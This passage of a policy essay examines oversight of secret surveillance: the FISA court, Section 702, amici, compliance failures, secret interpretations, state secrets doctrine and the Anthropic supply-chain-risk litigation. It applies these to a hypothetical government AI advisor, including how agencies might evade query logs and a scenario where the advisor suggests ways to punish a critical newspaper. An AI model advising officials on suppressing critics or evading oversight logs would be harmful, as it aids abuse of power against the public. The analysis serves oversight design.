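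If the judge refuses, the government can appeal to a three-judge Court of Review and then to the Supreme Court. If the judge approves, the businessman cannot appeal because he does not know about the approval. The Court of Review heard its first case in 2002, twenty-four years after Congress created it.

In 2025 the FISA court issued 278 orders based on probable cause. They covered an estimated 606 targets, 49 of them Americans, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

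### A whole programme for a year

Most of the surveillance that the court oversees falls under Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008. It let the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without a separate court order for each person. Section 702 surveillance had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, nearly 600 times as many as the individual orders covered.

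Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit certifications to the court, each describing a category of intelligence that the agencies want to collect. As of 2025 the court had approved four: foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and drug trafficking. Each certification comes with three sets of rules, which the judge reviews against the statute and the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches.

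Targeting rules govern whose messages the agencies may collect. Before targeting a phone number or email address, an analyst must write down the facts showing that its user is probably a foreigner outside the United States who is likely to have or exchange useful intelligence. The agencies also collect messages that Americans send to that person, so minimization rules limit what they may keep and share about those Americans. Intelligence reports often replace an American's name with "a U.S. person."

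Query rules cover searches of messages the government already holds, and require each search to be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence. Before FBI employees search for an American, they must write down a reason and get approval from a supervisor or a lawyer. Agencies must also record every search term that concerns an American. Congress has already required a kind of query log, though for a database rather than an AI advisor.

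When deciding whether to authorize another year of surveillance, the judge also considers how well the agencies followed last year's rules. ODNI says the agencies report every violation they identify to the court, which can demand explanations or narrow, change or end the surveillance. In February 2025 the court refused the first certification on drug trafficking because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not say clearly enough that information about an American must be necessary to an intelligence purpose, not just related to it. The agencies rewrote the rules, and the court approved them seven weeks later.

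### Someone to argue the other side

Until 2015, the FISA court nearly always heard only the government's lawyers, with no opposing lawyer to challenge their arguments. That year, after the Snowden disclosures, Congress required the court to keep a list of at least five outsiders with security clearances who can serve as amici curiae, or friends of the court. The judge must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant question of law, unless the judge finds that inappropriate. Some amici argue for privacy and civil liberties, and others explain technology.

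Amici have made a difference. In 2018 the FBI said it could not easily keep a separate record of its searches for information about Americans, and proposed not to keep one. Amici argued that the law required the record, and Judge James Boasberg agreed. The government appealed, and in July 2019 the Court of Review also ruled against it. Without the amici's argument, the court might have accepted the FBI's claim that keeping the record was impractical.

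But an amicus assists the judge and does not represent the target. Amici cannot appeal on their own, and they seldom take part in individual applications, where most disputes are about facts. In 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 to expand their role in cases involving politicians, journalists or religious groups, but the bill never became law.

Congress made smaller changes in April 2024. The court may now appoint several amici to one case, and it must generally appoint at least one for the yearly Section 702 review. It must also have attorneys examine individual applications. The same judge should usually handle every extension of surveillance against an American, since a judge who has read the earlier papers is more likely to notice when a fact changes. Applicants must disclose any information that might clear the target. Certain members of Congress and their staff can attend the court's proceedings,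 which lets the committees observe the executive without relying on its briefings.

### Is the court a rubber stamp?

By the usual count, the FISA court refused 11 of about 34,000 applications from 1979 to 2012. Critics have often cited these figures, which are roughly right but leave out most of the court's work, to argue that the court approves whatever the government asks for.

The FISA court's approval rate counts only final applications, which the government files after the court's staff have read a draft and asked questions about it. Suppose officials submit 100 drafts, withdraw five after a discouraging phone call, and rewrite twenty. If the judge signs the remaining 95, the approval rate is 100%, even though 25 of the drafts were withdrawn or rewritten.

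In an October 2013 letter from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA court), Walton wrote that the government changes many applications before final submission and withholds some altogether, often after hearing that a judge would not approve them. The court had begun to count the changes that summer. From July to September 2013, 24.4% of the matters it received ended in substantive changes, either to the government's information or to the powers the court granted. Lawfare noted that this figure excludes corrections of typing errors.

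Stephen Vladeck, a law professor, told the technology magazine CIO that the data was "practically useless" without knowing what kind of resistance the court had offered, and that he doubted the resistance was very forceful. A substantive change can be anything from adding a sentence about how to store recordings to removing half the targets.

Congress has since required the federal courts to publish yearly figures that count applications from the proposal stage. According to the Justice Department, the courts' figures for 2025 list 257 proposals for electronic surveillance or physical searches. The court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three outright, so about 39% were modified or denied at least in part. The department's own report shows only eight modifications to requests for electronic surveillance, and much of the difference arises because it counts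 final applications rather than proposed ones.

At least one of the 2025 refusals was on substantive grounds. In January, the FBI asked to use a classified surveillance technique, and the judge found that the FBI had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using each place or account it wanted to watch.

Like the FISA court, American judges in criminal cases approve nearly all the wiretaps that prosecutors request, because lawyers learn what judges will accept and don't request the rest. But a defendant can later challenge a criminal wiretap in court, while most FISA targets never learn that they were under surveillance. The approval rate therefore cannot show whether the FISA court is strict. Better evidence comes from cases where its judges approved something and later learned that the government had told them something untrue.

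### Finding out later

The court allowed the NSA to collect telephone records in bulk on the condition that analysts search them only for numbers they had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. The agency also ran an automatic "alert list", which compared each day's new records with about 17,800 numbers. Only about 1,900 of these had met the court's condition, but for more than two years the government told the court in its reports that all of them had.

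Justice Department lawyers noticed the problem during a briefing in January 2009 and told the court. The NSA explained that no single person there had understood how the whole system worked. Walton wrote in March that the agency had broken the rule so often that the rule had "never functioned effectively". For about the next six months, the NSA had to get the court's approval for each number before searching, except when a life was at risk.

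In May 2011 the government disclosed that the NSA had been collecting bundles of internet messages, some of them sent between people in the United States. Judge John Bates estimated that the NSA gathered as many as 56,000 purely domestic messages a year. That October he ruled that the agency's rules violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. He also complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had admitted a substantial misstatement about the scope of a major collection programme. The NSA tightened its rules, the court approved them in November, and the agency later deleted much of what it had collected.

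The next serious failure came to light in October 2016, when the government told the court that NSA analysts had been making searches that the 2011 rules prohibited. Judge Rosemary Collyer criticised the agency's "institutional lack of candor" because its own inspectors had known for months. In 2017 the NSA stopped the type of collection that had caused the problem.

In each of these cases the judges reacted firmly once they knew about the violations. They could impose rules that no committee member could, and the agencies had to obey or lose the programme. But the judges found out only because someone in the government told them, sometimes years late. Walton said in 2013 that the court had to rely on the accuracy of the information the government gave it and could not investigate violations itself. It has no inspectors and cannot log in to the NSA's systems.

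### The Carter Page applications

Errors in an individual application are even harder for a judge to detect. Between October 2016 and June 2017, four different judges approved surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, on suspicion that he was a Russian agent. After the House Intelligence Committee published a memo about the case in 2018, the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, investigated.

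Horowitz's December 2019 report identified 17 significant errors and omissions across the four applications. The FBI had not told the court that Page had once been an approved contact of the CIA and had told the CIA about his meetings with Russian intelligence officers, a history that made some of those meetings look less suspicious. The FBI had also relied heavily on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British spy working for Trump's opponents. In January 2017 Steele's main source contradicted parts of those reports in an interview with agents, but the later applications did not mention this. An FBI lawyer, Kevin Clinesmith, altered an email so that it denied Page's relationship with the CIA, and later pleaded guilty to a crime.

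The inspector general found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias led the FBI to open the wider investigation, but did not accept the bureau's explanations for the errors. The Justice Department conceded that the last two applications lacked probable cause.

Horowitz examined 29 other applications concerning Americans to see whether Page's case was unusual. The FBI is supposed to keep a file with a supporting document for every factual statement it makes to the court. In March 2020 he reported that four of the files were missing and that the other 25 applications all contained apparent errors or unsupported statements. In a fuller 2021 report, he counted more than 400 violations of the filing rules in the 29 applications. Of more than 7,000 applications since 2015, at least 183 had a missing or incomplete file. The Justice Department told the court that very few of the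 mistakes it confirmed were material.

That is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that the court would have let the FBI watch most of the targets anyway. But agents can have a file that supports every statement and still leave out important facts, and omissions did the most damage in Page's case. The four judges had no way of finding the missing CIA relationship. Uncovering it required both an inspector general with access to the FBI's records and a target who was politically famous.

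### Searches that nobody counted

The court appears to have had its greatest success in policing FBI searches for Americans. In the year to November 2021, the bureau searched Section 702 data using almost three million terms linked to Americans, most of them in one investigation of foreign hackers. A court opinion released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper searches, including searches for people arrested at protests, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

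Under pressure from the court and the Justice Department, the FBI changed its software so that employees had to choose to include Section 702 data in a search. The FBI also required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. The yearly count of searches fell to 119,383 in 2022, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). ODNI reports 57,094 for 2023, 5,518 for 2024 and 7,413 for 2025. In 2024, Congress wrote many of the FBI's new procedures into law and ordered the Justice Department to audit every such search within 180 days.

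However, the count omitted searches that FBI agents made with a filtering tool, which let them pick out people who had been in contact with a surveillance target and read their messages. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing by an advocacy group that wants a warrant requirement, reports that Justice Department overseers learned about the tool in August 2024. Nobody had recorded reasons for these searches, approved them in advance or audited them. The department told the court that the FBI had switched the tool off in early 2025. The Brennan Center concludes that the true number of searches for 2024 is unknown and probably can't be determined.

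The problem then reappeared. On 17 March 2026 the court approved another year of Section 702 surveillance in an opinion that is still secret. The New York Times, quoted by The American Prospect (2026), reported that the judge had objected to similar tools at agencies with access to the raw data and ordered them to "re-engineer the filter tools". An analyst could use such a tool to narrow a mass of messages step by step until only one person's remained, without ever typing an American's name, and the agencies apparently did not treat that as a search. Demand Progress (2026), another advocacy group, says the government kept no audit trail.

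The decline before 2024 was probably real, since the FBI had made its systems harder to misuse and the court was watching them. The size of the later decline is unknown. The inspector general reported in October 2025 that 98.6% of the FBI's searches for Americans followed the rules, but could not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the past", according to *Senators* (2026), a summary of reporting by WIRED. Even at that rate, about 100 of the 7,413 searches in 2025 would have been improper, and the rate doesn't cover searches that were never counted.

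The number of searches also doesn't show why the FBI made them. In 2025 it made 839 "sensitive" searches, for subjects such as journalists, elected officials and religious groups, more than three times as many as in 2024 (Mother Jones, *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law*, 2026). Some may have been meant to protect the subject, since the FBI searches for politicians and companies that foreign hackers are trying to attack. Senator Ron Wyden wrote to his colleagues that the FBI refused to explain the increase (Wyden, 2026). The FBI's deputy director must now approve sensitive searches. Dan Bongino, a conservative commentator, held that post for most of 2025. In May 2025, the FBI closed the internal office that audited its use of Section 702.

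### Law that the public cannot read

Because the FISA court meets in secret, it can interpret statutes in secret. The phone records programme relied on a section of the Patriot Act that allowed the government to demand records "relevant" to an authorized investigation. In 2006 the court accepted that everyone's call records were relevant, because investigators might need to search the whole collection to find a terrorist's contacts. Its order contained no legal analysis. A FISA judge first explained the reasoning in a full opinion in August 2013, after Snowden had exposed the programme. Two years later an ordinary appeals court, which had heard both sides in public, rejected that reasoning.

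A secret ruling on what a statute means affects more than one case. Voters, and legislators who have not seen the ruling, read the statute and think they know what it permits. A newspaper can report how often the government uses a power without knowing what the power is. This is worse than an ordinary secret operation because it also prevents citizens from debating the rule.

Congress now requires the government to review significant FISA court opinions for release, and since 2024 the government has had a 180-day deadline for each review. It published the opinions from early 2025, including both refusals, within about six months. They show that judges can explain a good deal without naming a target.

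Wyden says there is another secret interpretation, this time of Section 702, that directly affects Americans' privacy. He told the Senate that several administrations have relied on it (Congressional Record, 2026). People familiar with the matter told Mother Jones that it comes from a different opinion than the March 2026 one. Wyden made a classified letter about it available to House members. He was right about the phone records, which is a good reason to take him seriously, but outsiders cannot judge the interpretation while it remains secret.

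### The law expired and the surveillance continued

Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Congress extended it twice for short periods and that a further attempt failed with opposition from both parties. Many Democrats opposed an extension because of Pulte's appointment, and the section expired on 12 June.

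Section 702 surveillance changed very little because the 2008 law has a transition clause that keeps existing orders in force until they expire, and the court's March approval lasts for a year. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) cites a 2008 case in which Yahoo refused to hand over messages after an earlier surveillance law had lapsed, and the FISA court ordered it to comply. A company that refused now would face fines of at least $250,000 a day. Companies can still challenge an order before the court, which makes them one of the few parties other than the government that can appear there.

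The judge criticised the programme in the same opinion that allows it to continue. *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (2026), published by Senator Ron Wyden's office, includes an April letter in which the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, wrote that they expected the opinion's release within 15 days. The administration did not release it, and the Congressional Research Service found no published version as of 22 June. In July Todd Blanche, now the attorney general, answered "Yes" when senators asked in writing whether he would declassify it by the 180-day deadline. That deadline passed on 13 September, and *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported eleven days later that the opinion was still secret. Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff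 then demanded an explanation by 6 November. On 24 November EPIC, a privacy group, sued for the opinion, which was still unpublished in early December.

Members of Congress can read the opinion in secret, but the administration has hidden it from the public during the debate that the opinion would inform. The Justice Department is appealing the parts that restrict its filtering tools. The appeal is legitimate, and a higher court may decide that the lower court went too far, but only the government and a few people with clearances can follow the argument.

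Supporters of renewing Section 702 have a serious case, since the government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on it (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA's director asked Congress to restore the law. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants to do so before the new Congress meets in January, because he expects it to pass a very different version (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Wyden wants a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' messages and said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). As of 18 November negotiators had not settled whether to attach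 a renewal to the annual defence bill.

If Congress does nothing, the March approval runs out on 17 March 2027, and the government will generally have to seek an individual order for each target whose messages it collects inside the United States. The court received 257 proposals in 2025 and could not handle hundreds of thousands, and many of those targets would not meet the test for an individual order anyway. In June, Cotton and the Judiciary Committee's chairman, Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap, which might replace a system under a judge with one that the president alone controlled.

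If Congress puts an expiry date on permission to use an AI advisor, the date will end that use only if every order made under the law expires with it. A president who could keep consulting the advisor for nine months after a lapse would feel much less pressure to bargain.

### What would a judge approve?

Officials would not currently need a judge's permission to consult an advisor. FISA regulates how the government collects information and what it does with the results, and a request for advice is neither. The one likely exception is if an agency loaded Section 702 messages into the advisor and an official asked what they showed about an American, in which case the query rules would presumably apply. The March opinion, as the press has described it, supports this reading because the judge looked at what the filtering tools did rather than what the agencies called them.

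Congress could require a judge to approve each question officials ask the advisor. The FISA court did something close to this in 2009, when it made the NSA seek approval for every phone number. That worked because there were few phone numbers and the same test applied to all of them. If officials asked 10,000 questions a day, the advisor would receive as many questions in 37 minutes as the court received applications in all of 2025. Judges could review only a small class of questions this way, such as those about a particular American.

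The law already offers tests for that class. A judge could ask whether there is probable cause to think the person is a foreign agent, or whether the answer is necessary to an intelligence purpose, a test that the first drug-trafficking certification did not spell out. Neither test would help with a question about how to win a trade dispute or when to call an emergency session of Congress. Probable cause concerns facts about a person or place, and these questions may have no target.

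A judge could instead approve whole subjects for a year, as with a certification. This would be practical, but the subjects would have to be broad. FISA's definition of foreign intelligence includes information about a foreign power that relates to national defence or the conduct of foreign affairs. Used as a test for the advisor, this definition would allow almost any question a president might ask about another country. It would exclude a question about dividing the opposition at home, if the official described it honestly, but it would also exclude questions about hospitals, taxes and floods, which a government would want to ask.

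The most workable task for a court would be to approve rules for using the advisor and then check whether officials followed them. The rules could specify who may ask questions, who may see answers about Americans, and which purposes are forbidden. Congress would have to choose the forbidden purposes, because the Constitution gives judges no standard for seeking advice comparable to the Fourth Amendment's standard for searches. Congress could build on the existing ban on treating Americans as foreign agents solely because of their protected speech, for example by prohibiting officials from using the advisor to influence an election or find ways of punishing critics.

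Judges often decide whether someone acted for an improper purpose, such as firing an employee because of race, but they normally have documents, witnesses and a lawyer on each side. A FISA judge would have only an official's sworn explanation and perhaps an amicus. An official who requested every senator's debts would give a respectable reason, and the Page applications show that an incomplete account can look convincing.

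A complete query log would improve on this, because the judge could compare the official's explanation with the exact words of the question and with what the official asked next. Judging by the filtering tools, an agency might get around the log by letting officials browse the advisor's summaries, sort its forecasts or accept its unprompted suggestions. Its lawyers could then decide that none of this counted as a question. The court would have to define a use of the advisor by what the official learned, and it would need its own technical staff to test whether the log recorded every such use.

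The president's own questions to the advisor would be the hardest to regulate under any of these schemes. Even when it ruled against Nixon over the tapes, the Supreme Court recognized that presidents have a legitimate need for confidential advice. An administration would argue that a judge who approved its questions in advance was taking part in its decisions. Rules for the NSA or the FBI would be easier to defend, since those agencies have worked under the FISA court's orders for decades. But if the rules covered only those agencies, a president could avoid the court by moving the advisor to the White House.

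## Why ordinary courts defer to the executive on secrets

People who think a secret programme has harmed them have to sue in an ordinary federal court, because the FISA court hears almost nobody except the government. In an ordinary court, both sides can argue in public and the judge can order officials to stop. But most of these suits end before a judge decides whether the programme was legal.

### Proving an injury

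Plaintiffs must first show standing, which means they have suffered or will soon suffer a concrete injury, that the defendant caused it, and that a court could remedy it. The requirement comes from the Constitution and stops people from suing over a policy just because they dislike it.

A group of lawyers, journalists and human rights organizations challenged Section 702 on the day it became law in July 2008. They called and emailed people abroad for work whom the government was likely to watch, and some had begun flying overseas to talk in person. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that they lacked standing because their injury was not "certainly impending".

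For the plaintiffs to be harmed, Justice Samuel Alito wrote, the government would have to target one of their contacts, choose Section 702 over its other powers, get the FISA court's approval, succeed in intercepting something, and catch a conversation that included a plaintiff. The cost of the flights didn't count either, because people cannot create standing by paying to avoid a harm they cannot show is coming.

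Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought it was common sense that interception was very likely. Arithmetic supports him. If a lawyer has 500 conversations with likely targets, and the NSA has an independent 1% chance of intercepting each one, it has a more than 99% chance of intercepting at least one.

The plaintiffs also warned that if they could not sue, nobody could. Alito replied that prosecutors would have to tell defendants when they planned to use evidence from this surveillance, and those defendants could then object. The government's lawyer had assured the Court of this. But prosecutors had not been telling defendants when their evidence came from Section 702, and began only in late 2013, after the Snowden leaks.

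### The state secrets privilege

Plaintiffs who can show an injury still need evidence, and the government can withhold it by claiming the state secrets privilege. The modern rule comes from a lawsuit over the crash of an Air Force B-29 bomber, which caught fire over Georgia in October 1948 while testing secret electronic equipment. Nine men died, and the widows of three civilians on board sued for negligence. They asked for the accident report, and when the Air Force refused to show it even to the trial judge in private, the judge ruled for them.

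The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). It held that the head of a department must claim the privilege formally, after considering the matter personally. A judge then decides whether disclosure poses a "reasonable danger" of exposing military secrets. If it does, the plaintiffs cannot have the evidence, however badly they need it. The Court warned judges not to insist automatically on reading the disputed document, and the justices upheld the Air Force's claim without reading the report. The widows settled for about three-quarters of what the trial judge had awarded.

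In 2000 Judith Loether, the daughter of one of the dead engineers, found a declassified copy of the report through a website. It described an engine fire and the Air Force's failure to fit heat shields that its own orders required, but gave no details of the secret equipment. The families accused the government of fraud. An appeals court rejected that accusation in 2005, reasoning that officials early in the Cold War could honestly have wanted to hide even ordinary details of a B-29 and its mission. The court may be right, but the justices had accepted the government's secrecy claim without knowing that the report contained strong evidence of negligence.

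The privilege can defeat even plaintiffs who have proof. In 2004 the Treasury accidentally gave an Islamic charity's lawyers a top secret document that apparently showed the government had listened to their calls. An appeals court held that they could use neither the document nor their memory of it. A trial judge later ruled for the charity on public evidence alone, but in 2012 the appeals court reversed because Congress had not allowed this kind of damages claim against the government.

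Two Supreme Court decisions in March 2022 strengthened the state secrets privilege. One was *United States v. Zubaydah*. Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner whom the CIA had waterboarded, wanted two former CIA contractors to testify for a Polish criminal investigation. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that the CIA held him in Poland, but the Supreme Court ruled that a widely known fact can still be a state secret and let the government block the testimony. It reasoned that the contractors would in effect be confirming the site's location for the CIA, which could damage foreign agencies' trust in the CIA.

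In *FBI v. Fazaga*, decided the next day, three Muslim men said that the FBI had sent a paid informant to spy on mosques in southern California because of their religion. Under FISA, a judge can privately examine secret material to decide whether surveillance was lawful, and the men argued that this procedure replaced the privilege. The Court unanimously disagreed, but left open whether the government could use the privilege to have their case dismissed.

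### Judgments about security

Even when the privilege does not end a case, judges are reluctant to overrule officials on what security requires. Thomas Egan worked at a naval base in Washington state that serviced missile submarines. The Navy refused him a security clearance because of old criminal convictions and a past drinking problem, and he lost his job. He appealed to a board that hears federal employees' complaints.

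In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board could review whether the Navy had followed its procedures in denying Thomas Egan a security clearance, but not whether the denial was correct. A clearance decision is a prediction about whether someone might reveal secrets, and the Court thought outsiders were badly placed to make it. It added that courts have traditionally been reluctant to intrude on military and national security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise".

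Government lawyers have since cited *Egan* in disputes that have nothing to do with clearances. The words about Congress mean that much of this deference is a default that legislators can change. In a case the same year as *Egan*, about a CIA employee dismissed after disclosing that he was gay, the Supreme Court held that judges could still hear constitutional claims.

### Is deference justified?

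Judges defer partly because officials know more. An intelligence agency employs people who have studied one foreign army for twenty years, while a judge may have an afternoon to read about it. But judges decide cases about drug patents and bridge failures without being chemists or engineers, because each side brings experts. Judges' lack of expertise is a good reason to respect an agency's prediction about a foreign army, but a much weaker reason to accept an official's reading of a statute or word that a document contains secrets.

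Lawsuits can also reveal secrets by accident. A judge may not recognise which fact is sensitive, because foreign agencies can piece together facts that look harmless on their own. But FISA judges are ordinary trial judges who read highly classified papers, and since 1980 criminal courts have had a procedure for replacing secret evidence with summaries. Officials also have reasons to exaggerate the harm from disclosure. Erwin Griswold, who argued for the government in 1971 that newspapers should not publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any sign that publication harmed national security.

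The democratic argument for deference is that voters can remove a president who makes bad security decisions but cannot remove a judge. This is persuasive for a war that everyone can see. But voters can't punish a president for a programme they have never heard of, so the argument works for secret programmes only if Congress learns enough to act on voters' behalf.

### When the government lost

Courts do rule against the government on national security. Prisoners at Guantánamo Bay won Supreme Court cases in 2004, 2006 and 2008. In those cases, nobody disputed that the government was holding them. Challenges to surveillance have mostly needed a leak or an official admission.

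Snowden's documents on the phone records programme included a FISA court order requiring Verizon to hand over its customers' records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a customer, so it had the proof of injury that the *Clapper* plaintiffs lacked. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held that the Patriot Act did not authorize the programme. The government argued that Congress had approved its interpretation of the law by renewing it. The judges replied that Congress could not have approved one that the public and many legislators did not know about. They did not order an immediate halt, because the relevant section was about to expire. Congress ended the bulk collection that June.

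A jury convicted Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver, of sending money to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. He learned of the programme's role in his case because officials publicly cited it as a success after the leak. In September 2020 an appeals court in California ruled that the collection had been illegal and said it may well have been unconstitutional. The judges also said that the classified record did not support officials' public claims about how much the phone records had contributed, which was part of the reason they upheld his conviction.

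In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a Brooklyn man pleaded guilty to trying to support terrorism before prosecutors told him, in 2014, that they had used surveillance under Section 702. In December 2024, Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall ruled that the FBI had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching stored communications for his messages without a warrant, but she allowed the evidence because agents had relied on the law in good faith.

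Courts ruled on the surveillance of Moalin and Hasbajrami about 13 years after it took place, and neither man went free as a result. Their cases helped clarify the law, but they would not have discouraged an official who needed a secret power for only one election.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Courts have begun to decide how far to defer to the executive on AI. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, explains how the main case arose. Intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

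On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products might endanger national security. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with it. The department then formally designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes. One of them requires challenges to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

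On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memo relied heavily on the idea that Anthropic had backdoor access to models the military was using. The government later backed away from this idea and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings people cannot fully inspect.

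Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on security, but she quoted a Supreme Court decision that such concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". She could test the government's explanation without being an AI expert by comparing it with what officials had done. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to keep supplying its model, then called the model dangerous. Soon after the designation, one of his deputies told the company that a deal was "very close". Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government in the other case, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

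The D.C. Circuit was more cautious from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation while the case continued, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* describes how the judges weighed one company's finances against the prospect of having courts manage the military's AI supply during a war.

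In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld this designation by 2 to 1 on 25 September. The statute it applied covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so as to "deny" its use, while the statute in the California case concerns sabotage by an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding such a risk. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped it from performing some tasks for government users. The majority also held that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

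CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, describes how the judges disagreed. The majority thought the department deserved "more deference" on "assessments of national security" and held that the law required no bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception, and that a company openly enforcing its contract was not one. Her dissent was entirely about the meaning of the statute, so it offers no alternative theory of deference on AI.

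How much a court defers depends on how it reads the statute. If the law requires malice, a judge can look for evidence of it, and at the May hearing Henderson said she could find none. If any supplier able to restrict its own product counts as a risk, the main remaining question is how serious the risk is, and judges defer to the executive on that. The speed of AI progress also favours the executive, because a court's findings about the current model may not apply to the next one. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes Katsas telling Anthropic's lawyer that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today".

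The two rulings are hard to compare directly because Lin also considered Trump's order, the ban on contractors and evidence outside the department's file. The government told the appeals court that the two designations were "distinct agency actions" under different laws, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). But the judges also disagreed about why the government had acted, and the different statutes don't fully explain that disagreement.

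On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when the record of congressional debate pointed to a narrower law. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

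If the decision stands, it will be riskier for a company that supplies a government with an AI advisor to set conditions on how the advisor is used. The company may also be unable to enforce those conditions. Lin found that Anthropic could not directly see how the department used Claude. Claude Gov, the version built for national security users, records risk scores for their questions, but Anthropic has no access to the scores.

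### Who could sue over secret advice?

Anthropic could sue because the government had announced what it was doing. Suppose instead that officials secretly ask an AI advisor how to weaken a newspaper that criticizes them. On its advice, they delay a merger the owner needs, move public notices to a rival paper and change a postal discount. The owner can see all three decisions and the money they cost, but can't see that they belong to one plan.

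The owner would have standing to challenge some of these decisions separately, but each would have a plausible explanation in the official file. To challenge the plan itself, the owner would have to show that somebody asked the question, that the advisor suggested these steps, and that officials took them to punish the paper. That chain of events is at least as speculative as the one Alito rejected.

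An opposition party that lost an election because of the advisor's strategy would have an even weaker case, because it has no legal right to face opponents who lack good advice. Members of Congress who thought the advisor was undermining their institution would face *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), in which the Supreme Court held that individual legislators generally cannot sue over a loss of institutional power.

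Criminal defendants are better placed, because prosecutors must give notice when they use evidence from FISA surveillance. But no similar rule would make prosecutors reveal that an AI advisor had suggested whom to investigate or which charge to bring, and courts normally protect a prosecutor's strategy from disclosure.

A leaked transcript could give the newspaper standing to sue. The government could then refuse to confirm the transcript was genuine and claim the state secrets privilege over the rest of the records, as it did in *Zubaydah*. Its argument would be stronger if the advisor had also answered questions about foreign armies, since officials could say that any confirmation would expose what the system could do.

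A judge who got to read the exchange would probably defer if the question concerned a foreign threat. A question about how to hurt a newspaper would be much harder to defend, because it would be direct evidence of a motive that the First Amendment forbids. Lin had such evidence in the Anthropic case, partly because the president had posted it on social media.

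## Parliamentary committees, judges and expert bodies in other democracies

American courts and committees learn about secret programmes mainly from the agencies that run them. Britain, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands have tried to make their overseers less dependent on the agencies they oversee. In each country, judges or a similar independent body can stop certain spying operations that the government has approved, and some overseers can give their own staff direct access to an agency's computer systems. All four countries also rely on American intelligence, which has limited what their overseers may see.

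The table compares the main bodies by who appoints them, what they may see, whether they can block anything, and what technical skill they have.

| Body | Who appoints it | What it may see | Can it block? | Technical skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Parliament, from the prime minister's nominees | Secret files, though ministers can withhold some | No | Small general staff |
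| UK Judicial Commissioners | Prime minister, on the advice of senior judges and the justice minister | Warrant applications and, through inspectors, agency records | Yes | A panel of outside scientists |
| Canada's committee of parliamentarians | Government, on the prime minister's advice | Secret files, with several exceptions | No | Small general staff |
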